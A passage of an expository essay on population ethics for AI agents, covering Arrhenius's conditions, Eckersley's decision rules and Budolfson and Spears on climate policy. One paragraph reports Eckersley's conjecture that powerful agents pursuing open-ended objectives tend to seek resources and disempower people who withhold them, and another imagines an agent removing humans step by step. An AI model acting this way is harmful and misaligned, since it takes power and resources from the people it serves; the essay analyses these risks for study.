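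Treating unranked options as equal is risky for an agent that acts repeatedly. An agent following the lexical-threshold view could reduce a population of 1,000 humans to 990 and give the food of the missing ten to mice, since the view doesn't rank the new population as worse. It could then go from 990 to 980 for the same reason. After a hundred such moves there would be no humans left, although the view ranks that world below the one where the agent started. To avoid this, the agent would have to remember where it began, as it would with Parfit's ranking.

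Eckersley warns that people's answers to a series of pairwise questions contain the same conflicts as the theorems, so an agent can't escape those conflicts by learning a complete ranking from the answers, even though asking a human seems safest. One of his rules for uncertain orderings is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise to ask a human. This rule depends only on how likely each theory is to be right, not on how much is at stake under it, so a vast population of mice gets no extra weight for its size.

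Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. The exception for threats could cover many cases, because an agent can score higher on total, average and critical-level objectives by controlling more resources. An agent unsure which objective is right could therefore still be sure it wants more resources, and anyone who withheld resources would threaten all three objectives.

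### Which bad implications affect a choice

Arrhenius's conditions cover every possible population, but an agent can choose only among feasible ones. If a ranking violates the quality condition, the violation affects the agent's choice only if some vast population with very low welfare is feasible and scores higher than every other feasible option.

For governments, this often makes the differences between theories unimportant. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, suggest that all the theories may recommend the same climate policy. Budolfson and Spears explain that politics limits how fast countries can cut emissions, and that governments can often choose only between broad policies. If the total and average views both favour cutting emissions faster than is politically possible, both recommend going as fast as possible,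 even if they disagree about how bad a slower pace would be.

The two views can agree about population growth. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at level 10, and ten billion future people would live at level 50. The average over all of history would be 13.6, but it would rise to 16.5 if there were instead 20 billion future people at level 49. Both views favour the larger future, although everyone in it is slightly worse off.

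Budolfson and Spears suggest testing policies against a family of objectives by varying both the critical level and the power α in the N^α formula from the professor example. A policy that comes out best throughout the range is safe to choose without deciding which theory is right. This works well when the options are few and similar, but it doesn't settle the choice between O'Brien's humans and mice. With no critical level, the preferred option switches from 1,000 humans to 24 million mice when α reaches about 0.5, halfway between the average and total views.

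Satisfying more of the conditions doesn't guarantee a better choice. With 100 units of resources and the logarithmic curve, a population of one maximized average welfare, while a population of 37 people with lives well worth living maximized total welfare, even though the average view satisfies the quality condition and the total view violates it.
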